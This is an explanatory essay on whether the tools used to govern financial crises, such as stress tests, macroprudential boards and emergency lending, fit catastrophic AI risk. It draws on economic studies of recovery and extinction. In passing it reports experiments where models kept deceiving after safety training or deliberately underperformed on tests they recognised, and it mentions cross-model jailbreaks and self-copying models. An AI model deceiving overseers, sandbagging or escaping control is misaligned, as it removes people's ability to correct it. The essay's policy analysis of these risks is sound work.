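# Where the comparison between financial crises and AI catastrophe breaks down

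## What the comparison claims

In a financial crisis, banks and markets stop supplying the credit and payments that the rest of the economy depends on. Governments have lived through many of these crises and wrote much of today's banking law soon after them. They have no comparable experience with an AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm caused by AI systems or by people misusing them. Since 2023, several policy analysts and AI researchers, and more recently the US government, have looked to finance for ways to govern advanced AI.

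The comparison makes two claims. The first is that danger is building up among AI developers much as it did among banks before 2008. The second is that the tools governments use on banks, many of which take effect only after something has gone wrong, would also work for AI. Those tools could fail for AI even if the first claim is true.

### The crisis of 2008

In the early 2000s, American lenders made large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and the securities lost value. These losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but they don't fully explain the crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US central bank (the Federal Reserve), observed in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012) that world stock markets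 sometimes lose more on paper in a day than subprime mortgages lost in the entire crisis. He therefore separates the trigger from the vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that turned a moderate loss into a collapse.

Leverage was one of them. A firm with $40 of assets and $1 of its owners' money has borrowed the other $39, so a 2.5 percent fall in the assets' value wipes out the owners' stake. The International Herald Tribune (2011) reported that the five largest US investment banks had about that ratio by one measure. Much of the borrowing was also hard to see. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found it in derivatives, in separate entities that did not appear on the firms' balance sheets, and in accounts that firms adjusted to look better before publishing them.

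The investment banks also borrowed for very short periods, often overnight. In a repo, the usual form of such a loan, the borrower hands over securities as collateral and receives their value less a safety margin, called the haircut. If a firm holds $100 of mortgage securities and the haircut is 5 percent, it can borrow $95. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20 percent, they will renew only $80 the next morning, and the firm has to find $15 at once. When it and other firms in the same position sell securities to raise the money, the price drops. This weakens everyone who holds similar securities, including firms that had no dealings with the first seller, and lenders raise haircuts again in response. Bear Stearns, an investment bank with assets 38 times its tangible equity, collapsed this way in March 2008. It lost its overnight funding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with more than $29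 billion of government assistance, according to a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010).

So the trouble spread between firms that owed each other money, and also between firms that didn't but had bought the same kind of asset. Economists call the second route common exposure, and it matters a good deal for AI.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole stops working. The standard financial definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the IMF, BIS and FSB wrote for the G20 governments. It requires that an impairment of the financial system disrupts financial services and that the disruption could seriously damage the real economy. The definition rests on the idea of a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction.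 Each bank weighs its own risk against its own return and has no reason to count what its failure would do to everyone else. By the time the US inquiry reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on payments. The inquiry noted that many of the people who suffered had followed all the rules.

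### From build-up to reform

Reactive governance means rules and rescues that come mainly after a failure has shown they are needed. In finance, it has five steps.

1. Build-up. Firms take on similar risks while profits are good. Warnings usually exist. Before 2008 they included runaway house prices and widespread reports of predatory lending, and the inquiry concluded that regulators had ample power to act in many areas and chose not to use it.
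2. Crisis. A trigger exposes the weakness and lenders pull out together. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer AIG came close, and credit markets seized up.
3. Halt and rescue. Authorities stop the spread by suspending trading, taking over failing firms or lending to firms that nobody else will lend to. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman fail, then saved AIG.
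4. Recovery. Confidence and credit return, slowly. Bernanke gives much of the credit in the United States to the stress tests of spring 2009, which checked whether each large bank could survive a specified severe scenario.
5. Reform. Governments rewrite the rules. After 2008 this produced the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international standard that requires banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money.

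Then the build-up starts again, often just outside the new rules. The banking panics of the nineteenth century led the United States to create the Federal Reserve and, later, deposit insurance. These protections largely ended runs by ordinary depositors. Over the following decades, a "shadow banking" system of investment banks, money market funds and repo lenders grew outside both protections, and the run of 2008 happened in that system.

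The third step was less orderly than it looks in a list. The inquiry found no comprehensive plan for containment. A month before Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures the firm's derivative contracts created. Officials improvised and made inconsistent choices, some of which deepened the panic. They could recover from these mistakes, up to a point, because the government still had money and legal authority after each one. Every step after the crisis itself depends on the government keeping both.

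### Why AI looks similar

Finance and AI are obviously alike in their opacity. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argues that both industries run on mathematical models that executives barely understand, and that boards and regulators understand even less. During the financial crisis, for example, AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of their own firm's derivatives. But those terms were written in contracts, and an auditor with enough access could have added up the exposure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which otherwise argues for borrowing from bank regulation, concedes that AI capability has no balance sheet that an auditor could check in this way.

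The comparison also points to competition. Before 2008, pay schemes rewarded quick deals, and firms could partly choose their regulator, in what the inquiry called "a race to the weakest supervisor." An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes AI as the same type of collective-action failure, in which everyone understands the risk but nobody has an incentive to bear the whole burden of reducing it. According to the piece, no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China makes a comparable commitment. This seems to be the strongest part of the diagnosis, since it depends only on each rival losing by slowing down alone, and not on any technical likeness between a mortgage and a language model.

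The case for correlated failure is plausible but less well supported. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, draw on overlapping training data, similar designs, the same cloud providers and the same testing tools. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak that works on one company's system may work on several others before any of them has finished its internal review. This common exposure resembles many banks holding the same securities rather than a chain of unpaid debts, because one model's failure does not by itself weaken the next. No one can yet say how large the exposure is. Mehta notes that banks had reported to regulators for decades before anyone could measure the links between them, and the equivalent measurements for AI do not exist.

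Finally, the harm falls on others. A developer collects the revenue from a capable model, while the victim of a cyberattack or a weapon that it helped to make may never have used the model. The comparison holds here except in scale. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) write in *The AI Power Paradox* that the possible damage from AI "has no obvious cap."

INSEAD Knowledge points to another difference, which weakens the remedy more than the diagnosis. Financial regulators have long records of earlier crises and know roughly what the next one will look like, but AI has no comparable history. Governments would also have less time to respond to an AI emergency. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe stress, which gives governments a month to coordinate, whereas INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a serious AI emergency would allow a day at most. That figure is a judgement not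 based on data, but the true figure is probably far below 30 days.

### How the borrowing spread

In August 2023, the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group named the idea in a short paper, *Technoprudentialism*. The term refers to an approach that would identify and reduce systemic risks from new technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation. It is modeled on macroprudential regulation, rules meant to protect the stability of the whole financial system and not only the soundness of each firm. Bernanke recalls that before 2008 no US agency had a mandate or enough authority to regulate this way.

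Eurasia Group also says that macroprudential bodies work largely above normal politics, and hopes the same will be true for AI. But the US inquiry found that the financial industry had played a key role in weakening the constraints on itself. Mehta points out that even after the reforms, the US tightened its procedure for designating systemically important firms in 2023, and regulators proposed in 2026 to undo part of that change.

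Ian Bremmer, Eurasia Group's president, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, set out the institutions in *Foreign Affairs* the same month. The main idea they borrow from finance is a Geotechnology Stability Board. It copies the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate their response. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) places the new board alongside an arms-control regime between the United States and China and a scientific panel similar to the UN's climate panel. The board would assess vulnerabilities and react when disruptions occur. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so.

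Bremmer and Suleyman make precaution their first principle because some harms from AI may be irreversible, and governments should prevent these "rather than mitigate them after the fact." They also write that governments can do little to stop models from spreading once developers have trained them. Given both points, the board's power to take down a model looks weak in the case where people would most want it.

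EU lawmakers adopted the vocabulary next. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk." The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain." The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic.

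Only that last element, propagation, recalls the financial concept. A bank is systemic because of its place among other institutions, whereas the EU AI Act treats a model as systemic because of what it can do and how many people it reaches, so a model could qualify even if no other AI existed. The Act's *Recital 110* lists varied examples, including disinformation, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has made uncertainty part of the law under a flexible label, which seems fair. Tools for stopping contagion between firms therefore do not necessarily suit everything that European law calls systemic.

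By 2026, writers and policymakers were borrowing more specific ideas from financial regulation. Mehta described AI governance as "structurally analogous" to banking before 2008 and proposed safety buffers for developers based on Basel III. In July the US government was considering an independent watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American securities brokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that an industry body can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

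### Two questions that people confuse with this one

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate worry, that the use of AI within finance, including by banks, could make an ordinary financial crisis more likely or worse. If many investors rely on a few similar models, they may take the same positions and sell at the same moment, faster than people would. The proposed remedies are mostly adjustments to existing ones, such as recalibrating the capital and liquidity that banks must hold. The danger is still to the financial system, and central banks keep their usual powers over it. The two subjects overlap in places. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes a letter in which the Financial Stability Board in effect asks for safety controls on frontier models before release, partly for the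 sake of banks.

A crash in the shares of AI companies would be a separate case. When technology shares collapsed in the early 2000s, investors lost more than $8 trillion on paper, at least as much as they lost in the later fall in house prices. A short, mild recession followed, with no major financial instability. Bernanke attributes this difference to many kinds of investor sharing the technology losses, while the mortgage losses fell on a few heavily indebted firms at the centre of the system. Under guidance from the IMF, BIS and FSB, a fall in asset prices is systemic only if it disrupts a financial service. A crash in AI shares could meet that test if banks had lent heavily against the shares or the data centres. It would then be a financial crisis, for which governments have financial remedies, and it could happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

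### Three grades of AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ most in how far people can recover from them. The mildest grade is large harm with recovery. An AI-assisted attack might shut down payment systems or hospital records for weeks at enormous cost before engineers restore the systems and someone covers the losses. The middle grade is mass-casualty harm with partial recovery, such as an epidemic from a pathogen designed with a model's help. Institutions survive and rebuild despite the permanent loss of life. The gravest grade is irreversible harm, with human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems as the extreme cases.

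These grades describe societies, and individuals may fare worse than their society does. Some families never regained what they lost in 2008, although the American economy recovered. An event's grade also reveals little about how the event began. A model that copies itself onto outside computers might do no visible damage in its first week, and the event could end in any of the three grades.

People disagree about how likely irreversible harm is. Those who take it seriously point to experiments, several of which Mehta cites, in which models kept behaving deceptively after safety training or deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. They infer that people could permanently lose control of more capable systems. Doubters answer that experimental results do not show how deployed systems will behave, and that a runaway AI remains "admittedly speculative," as Bremmer and Suleyman put it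 in 2023.

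## Losses that can be recovered and losses that cannot

Evidence on how banking crises affect economies casts doubt on the belief that financial losses are always recovered. The case for responding to financial failures after they happen rests on that belief. It assumes that prices come back, firms rehire, and governments have time to write better rules. If this were always true, finance would differ from AI in a simple way, because the losses from an AI catastrophe might be permanent.

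### What banking crises leave behind

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. A crisis normally qualifies if a country's banks show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government intervenes on a large scale, for example by nationalising big banks or guaranteeing their debts. The database measures the output lost in each crisis as the total shortfall from the pre-crisis trend over four years. The median shortfall is about 32 percent of one year's output in high-income countries and 11 percent in the rest. Governments' median direct spending on rescuing their banks is 6.7 percent of GDP in high-income countries and 7.5 percent in the rest.

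Countries vary widely around these medians. Ireland lost 108 percent of a year's output after 2008 and spent 38 percent of GDP on its banks. The United States lost 30 percent and spent 4.5 percent, and many crises in poorer countries show no output loss. The figures also include the effects of other events around a crisis, such as the 2014 oil-price collapse, which hurt both economies and their banks. And four years is too short to tell whether a loss is permanent. The database treats a crisis as over once output and credit begin two straight years of growth, which may be long before a country recovers what it lost.

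*Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) traces real income per person through 100 systemic banking crises between 1857 and 2013, 63 in advanced economies and 37 in larger emerging markets. Income fell by an average of 11.3 percent from peak to lowest point. It took an average of 8.4 years to regain the old peak (the median was 6.5), and in 43 of the 100 cases it began falling again before it got there. The United States needed ten years after 1929 and six after 2007. Some of the longest recoveries had other causes too. Spain's, after its crisis of 1931, took 26 years and included a civil war. For most of the countries hit in 2007 and 2008, the recovery dates are based on forecasts.

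Regaining the old peak is a lenient test of recovery. Without a crisis, an economy that normally grows 2 percent a year would be 17 percent larger after eight years. If it has only returned to its old peak by then, it is still about 15 percent below where it would have been.

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena 2008) examined whether output ever returns to that path. It estimated how a crisis changes a country's growth in the following years, then added up the effects on the level of output. In its sample of 190 countries, output stayed below its earlier path by about 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10 percent after a banking crisis, and 15 percent when the two occurred together. Growth returned to its normal rate, but without the faster growth needed to close the gap. The paper found that output partly rebounded after civil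 wars but found no significant rebound after financial crises.

Cerra and Saxena later extended the result to ordinary recessions in *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* (2017). In one of their examples, the White House's economic advisers forecast in 2009 that American output would be back on its old trend by 2011, but in 2014 it was still well below that trend. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) notes that the gap between actual and potential output narrowed in the official estimates largely because forecasters had lowered their estimates of potential output.

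Researchers disagree about how large and how permanent the loss is. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, warned that the standard method's results are very sensitive to how the researcher specifies the model. They re-estimated the effect with a more direct method on 99 countries and still found a loss of around 10 percent with little sign of recovery. Christina and David Romer graded financial distress in advanced countries from reports written at the time, so that hindsight could not influence which episodes counted as crises. They concluded, by contrast, that the declines are "highly variable, on average only moderate, and often temporary" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*). The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that the average fall in their study was about 3 to 4 percent, with Japan accounting for much of the lasting effect.

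The estimates differ partly because they come from different samples. The Romers studied modern rich countries, while the larger estimates include many poorer ones and, in Reinhart and Rogoff's case, the nineteenth century. For a rich country today, the smaller estimate may be the better guide. But even a temporary fall causes a permanent loss, because an economy that returns to its trend does not make up the output it lost in the meantime.

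Some of the damage from financial crises is not economic. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014), in *Economic Suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America*, associated the recession with at least 10,000 additional suicides between 2008 and 2010. Total deaths may nevertheless have fallen, though that would not make up for the loss to the people who killed themselves or to their families. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024) compared harder-hit and less-hit parts of the United States and estimated that a rise in unemployment as large as the one after 2007 lowered yearly mortality by 2.3 percent, partly because reduced economic activity made the air cleaner.

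Financial crises leave permanent damage, to output and to people, so it is too simple to say that their losses can be recovered while those from an AI catastrophe may not be. But a country can still function after a banking crisis, because it has a workforce, a government and a growing economy, even if the economy is smaller than it might have been.

### The survival term

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, put this difference into a formula in a lecture of May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). It adapts the usual way in which economists add up welfare over time:

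W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

W is total welfare as seen from today. The integral sign and dt add up welfare at every moment t from now into the indefinite future. At each moment, cₜ is consumption and u(cₜ) is the wellbeing people get from it. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later wellbeing less weight, depending on the discount rate ρ. At 2 percent a year, wellbeing 35 years from now counts about half as much as wellbeing today. E is the expected value, the average over all possible futures weighted by probability.

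The new element is the survival term Sₜ, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A financial crisis lowers cₜ, perhaps permanently, but leaves Sₜ at 1. Because Sₜ multiplies everything else in each term, extinction makes every later term in the sum 0. In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that nothing can leave, and an absorbing loss is one that ends in such a state. Leigh observes that most of economics deals with mistakes people can recover from, such as a bad policy that a later government repeals.

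For simplicity, this example measures losses in output instead of wellbeing. Suppose the net discount rate, which is the discount rate minus the growth rate of output, is 2 percent a year. All future output is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times one year's output today.

Suppose a crisis cuts output by 10 percent, and output then recovers evenly over eight years. The yearly losses are 10 percent, 8.75 percent, 7.5 percent and so on down to 1.25 percent, which add up to 45 percent of one year's output before discounting. Over 50 years, a permanent 5 percent cut loses 250 percent of one year's output, and the end of all output is a loss of 5,000 percent.

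| Loss | Cost at a net rate of 2% | Cost at a net rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% cut, healing evenly over eight years (before discounting) | 45% of one year's output | 45% |
| Permanent 5% cut | 250% | 100% |
| End of all output | 5,000% | 2,000% |

The discount rate matters a great deal, and economists disagree about it. Leigh notes that much of economics uses rates of 3 to 5 percent, which suit streams of income but give strange results for lives. At 5 percent, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. A higher rate narrows the gap between the rows without changing their order.

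The permanent losses that Cerra and Saxena found look much worse in these terms than the visible slump. A lasting 10 percent cut would cost 500 percent of a year's output, eleven times as much as the crisis that heals and a tenth as much as extinction. Measured in output alone, extinction is like ten very bad banking crises. That seems wrong because the example leaves out what survivors can do next, and extinction leaves no survivors. After a permanent cut, people still earn the other 90 percent, and they can reform the banks, compensate some of the victims and perhaps find new sources of growth that more than make up for the loss.

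Repeated exposure widens the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable losses. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable loss. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, and the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 percent. In Leigh's formula, a constant risk of this size has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. This lowers the value of the future from 50 years' output to about 33, even before anything has gone wrong.

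Recoverable losses do not accumulate this way. Laeven and Valencia record four systemic banking crises in Argentina since 1980 and three in Chad since 1983, and both countries survived each one. A government can therefore judge its financial rules by their average results, accepting a crisis every few decades if the gains in good years outweigh the losses. After an absorbing loss, there may be no later good years to make up for it. The total risk is lower if the danger lasts only for a limited period, as it might if people learn to control advanced AI. For example, a 1 percent annual risk that lasts ten years leaves about a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

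### What prevention is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much a government should spend, which Leigh's formula does not specify. He starts with the value of a statistical life, the figure governments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. US agencies use about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of one death is worth $100,000, more than the country's yearly output per person. He draws a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

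However, most of a risk may be impossible to remove, and safety spending may work badly. In Jones's model, a typical person therefore chooses between consuming income now and spending some of it to lower the chance of extinction. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar adds as much value through expected future life as it would through present consumption. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should then equal the product of the spending's effectiveness, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

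Jones uses deliberately cautious numbers. He sets the effectiveness of spending at 0.01, meaning that a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. He sets the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so spending would be a little under 2 percent of income.

The full model has more parts, and its baseline gives a much larger answer. It assumes:

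- a single 1 percent risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years if nobody spends anything;
- that spending can remove at most half of this risk;
- that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a value of life of $10 million, and no value at all for future generations.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. It rises to 29.5 percent if the calculation also counts as many future people as are alive today.

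Jones treats all of these inputs as uncertain. He ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varied the other main assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

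Those zeros come from combinations of a small risk and safety work that achieves little. If spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, or the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero. His result therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York economist Danial Lashkari presses both points in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). Jones supports his assumed level of risk with a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of an existential outcome was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari lists biases that could distort such answers and quotes critics who consider the survey slanted towards extinction. He also doubts that one can separate safety spending from slower AI development, since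 most proposals for reducing the danger also affect development. This is a serious difficulty for the model, which takes the arrival of AI as given and counts only the money spent on safety. If the effective measures mainly delay AI, the model leaves out the loss from postponing its benefits.

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but questions whether people value survival the way Jones assumes, using asteroid defence as a test. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence and thereby lowered the chance of losing its population over ten years by about 12 in a million. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

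This could mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, that they misjudge tiny probabilities, or that each country waits for others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The last two explanations describe failures of government. Neither undermines Jones's advice, but both make it less likely that anyone will follow it. Chevalier expects countries to be even more inclined to wait for others with AI, because a country that holds back also gives up immediate profits.

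In *I think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the work, disputes the premise that AI could cause human extinction. Gans argues that a superintelligent AI would have reason to kill people if they threatened its existence, but that people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable to them. This argument does not address a system that causes harm in pursuit of some other goal, and Gans agrees that malicious people could do serious damage with weaker AI. Jones includes such people in the risk, such as someone who uses AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox.

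In the baseline version of Jones's model, avoiding a 1 percent chance that everybody dies is worth exactly as much as avoiding an epidemic certain to kill one person in a hundred, because each individual faces the same odds either way. The model counts only the deaths of people now alive. Jones's numbers therefore support preventing mass death of any kind, but they do not measure what is special about a loss with no survivors. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, see an advantage in this approach. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and that voters need not accept extreme sacrifices for distant generations.

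### How far the difference reaches

A defender of reactive governance can accept all of this and reply that extinction is a small part of the subject. Most harms people expect from AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and faulty decisions in hospitals or courts, leave a functioning society behind. Even very grave outcomes need not be final. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power as possible catastrophes that do not end in death. People have reversed bad distributions of power before, though it has sometimes taken generations. On this view, a theory built around a term that switches from 1 to 0 is of little use to officials in the cases they will face.

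Much of the reply is right, and the earlier arithmetic supports it. If output falls by 10 percent and recovers evenly over 80 years, the total loss, discounted at 2 percent, is about 250 percent of one year's output, the same as the loss from a permanent 5 percent cut. For people alive today, a loss that takes 80 years to repair is hardly different from a permanent one. In this sense, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much people lose, how long repair takes and what it costs. Many financial crises are partly irreversible, and many AI failures would be too.

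But the scale still has an end, where no one has the means to respond. Leigh makes a related distinction about speed, arguing that late action can still save people from many environmental harms and some pandemics, but much less often from events that arrive abruptly or spread faster than institutions can react. A society that loses half its output can begin repairs if it keeps a working government, but it may be unable to begin after a smaller loss if it also loses control over the systems that run its economy.

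The mildest grade of AI catastrophe, large harm followed by recovery, differs little from a financial crisis. An attack that shuts down payments for several weeks is comparable to a banking crisis, and might well cost less than the median one. Governments can compensate victims and change the rules afterwards, and waiting for better information before regulating may be reasonable. Responding after the fact might still fail, but for reasons other than the permanence of the loss.

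Reactive governance is still possible after mass-casualty harm, the middle grade, because governments can learn from the first disaster and try to prevent the next one. But no later reform makes up for the deaths. Financial crises have also caused some permanent harm, though nothing like an engineered epidemic that kills millions. Jones's reasoning applies fully here, since it depends on the number of deaths and not on whether anyone survives.

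The difference holds completely only for the most severe grade, and even within that grade, extinction differs from permanent loss of control. If people survive under AI systems that they can no longer correct, Leigh's survival term stays at 1. Their wellbeing could be anything from tolerable to terrible, and the formula alone does not determine how bad the outcome would be. Leigh nevertheless puts any catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery in the same class as extinction. This is debatable as a theory of welfare, because a comfortable life without control is surely better than no life, but it is correct for reactive governance, which requires people who can still write and enforce rules after a failure.

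## Emergency lending and why AI has no counterpart

A functioning government can respond unusually well to a banking panic because its central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent institutions when nobody else will. One loan can stop and even reverse the damage, and the borrower repays the money. This works because of particular features of banking that failures of AI systems mostly lack.

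### How a run ruins a sound bank

Banks accept deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and put most of the money into loans that take years to repay. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out the standard model of how this can lead to a bank run. In the model, an investment pays well if held for two periods but returns only the original sum if ended after one. Some savers will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A bank pools everyone's savings and promises early withdrawers a little more than they put in, which insures savers against the risk of needing their money early.

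Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each in a bank, which invests the money and promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. The investment doubles if left alone. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays them $30 and the other $70 grows to $140. Each of the 75 who waited gets about $1.87, which is more than they would have got by withdrawing early. But if all 100 expect a rush, even those who don't need cash will try to withdraw first, because the bank can raise only $100. That runs out after about 83 people, and the rest get almost nothing. In this example, a depositor who expects more than two-thirds of the others to withdraw does better by withdrawing too.

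Calm and panic are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently given what everyone else is doing. Diamond and Dybvig note that the shift from one to the other could depend on almost anything. A false rumour would be enough to cause a panic, even if every loan the bank had made was good. The bank could remove the danger by promising early withdrawers only their original $1, but then it would give savers nothing they couldn't get by holding the investment themselves. A run also hurts people who never had a deposit there, because the bank calls in loans and borrowers abandon productive projects.

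Real banks have a cushion of owners' money, and a run can destroy that too. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 90, so its owners' stake is 10. Depositors ask for 45, and the bank has to sell loans and securities in a hurry to buyers who will pay only 70 percent of their value. To raise 45, it must sell assets worth about 64, which leaves it with about 36 when it still owes its remaining depositors 45. The bank was solvent before the run, and the forced sale has left it about 9 short. It would have survived if buyers had paid at least 82 percent.

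Now suppose the central bank lends the bank 45 and takes some of its assets as collateral. The bank can then pay the departing depositors without selling any assets. It still has assets of 100, and it owes 45 to the central bank and 45 to depositors, so the owners still have their 10, less interest. When the panic passes, the bank can attract deposits again and repay the loan.

### Bagehot's rule and the power to create money

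The usual advice on such loans came out of the failure of Overend and Gurney, London's largest dealer in commercial bills. The firm had moved into long-term, speculative lending, much of it to shipping and railways, the new technologies of the time. In 1865 it sold shares to the public while hiding large bad debts. When it ran short of cash in 1866, the Bank of England refused to rescue it, and a widespread panic followed. Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, published the advice seven years later. Danielsson (2026), in *Bailouts*, gives the conventional summary: lend freely, at a penal rate of interest, and against good banking securities.

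The rule calls for lending freely because this convinces depositors that the bank will not run out of cash, which removes their reason to rush to withdraw. The high rate makes banks try every other source first, and the collateral protects the lender if the bank fails anyway. Central bankers find the rule hard to follow in a crisis, when politicians are pressing them and normally safe assets have become hard to value. Banks also delay asking for help, because borrowing from the central bank reveals that private lenders have turned them down. During the Great Depression, the US government's emergency lender published a list of its borrowers, which deterred other banks from applying.

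A central bank can lend freely because it creates the balances that banks use to pay one another. It doesn't have to collect taxes or find a saver first. In a run, everyone wants the same thing at once, and one institution can make more of it within hours at almost no cost.

Sometimes a promise of support is enough to stop a panic. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can rule out runs in their model, since a depositor who is sure to be paid has no reason to rush to withdraw. They suggest that a lender of last resort may play a similar role, but they do not model one. Cochrane and Seru (2024), in *Ending Bailouts, at Last*, dislike most such interventions but describe how, in March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds and their prices recovered without huge purchases.

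The power has limits. The Federal Reserve already existed in 1933 and failed to stop the banks from collapsing. A central bank can create only its own currency, and if it creates too much, prices rise. Cochrane and Seru interpret the recent inflation as a sign that the US government is close to the limit of what it can borrow and print for rescues.

### Rescuing banks that have really lost the money

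Emergency lending suits a bank that is illiquid, meaning it can't pay today although its assets exceed its debts. It does not fix insolvency. Suppose the assets in the earlier example are really worth 80 against deposits of 90. The central bank lends 45, the first depositors are repaid in full, and the central bank has first claim on the collateral. That leaves 35 for the 45 still owed to everyone else, or 78 cents on the dollar. If the bank had closed before the run, all depositors would have received 89 cents, so the loan has moved the loss onto those who stayed. Covering the shortfall takes a bailout, in which somebody, usually the taxpayer, gives the bank money or takes on its losses.

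Officials often can't tell in time whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. As Danielsson points out, a bank that looked solid last month may now be unable to sell assets that everyone considered safe, and whether it is insolvent depends on prices that nobody will quote. Governments therefore tend to rescue banks when in doubt.

In 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion for the main rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), of which the Treasury eventually paid out $444 billion. In its final accounting, CBO (2024), the budget office of the US Congress, put the net cost at $31 billion. Support for financial institutions earned the government $9 billion overall, despite a $15 billion loss on AIG. Help for homeowners, mostly in grants, cost $31 billion, and help for the car industry cost $12 billion.

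*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas 2019) puts the direct cost of the 2008 bailouts as a whole far higher, at about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of GDP in 2009. It counts the risk taxpayers carried as a cost even where no loss followed. Someone who insures a neighbour's house for free has given away something valuable even if the house doesn't burn down. Lucas's figure is therefore the better guide to what the rescue was worth to those who received it. CBO says the final cost of TARP was near the low end of what it had initially expected. The largest direct beneficiaries of the bailouts were the financial institutions' unsecured creditors, who had lent without collateral and would otherwise have borne much of the loss. But even $500 billion is small compared with the output the United States lost after 2007, about 30 percent of one year's GDP by the estimate given earlier.

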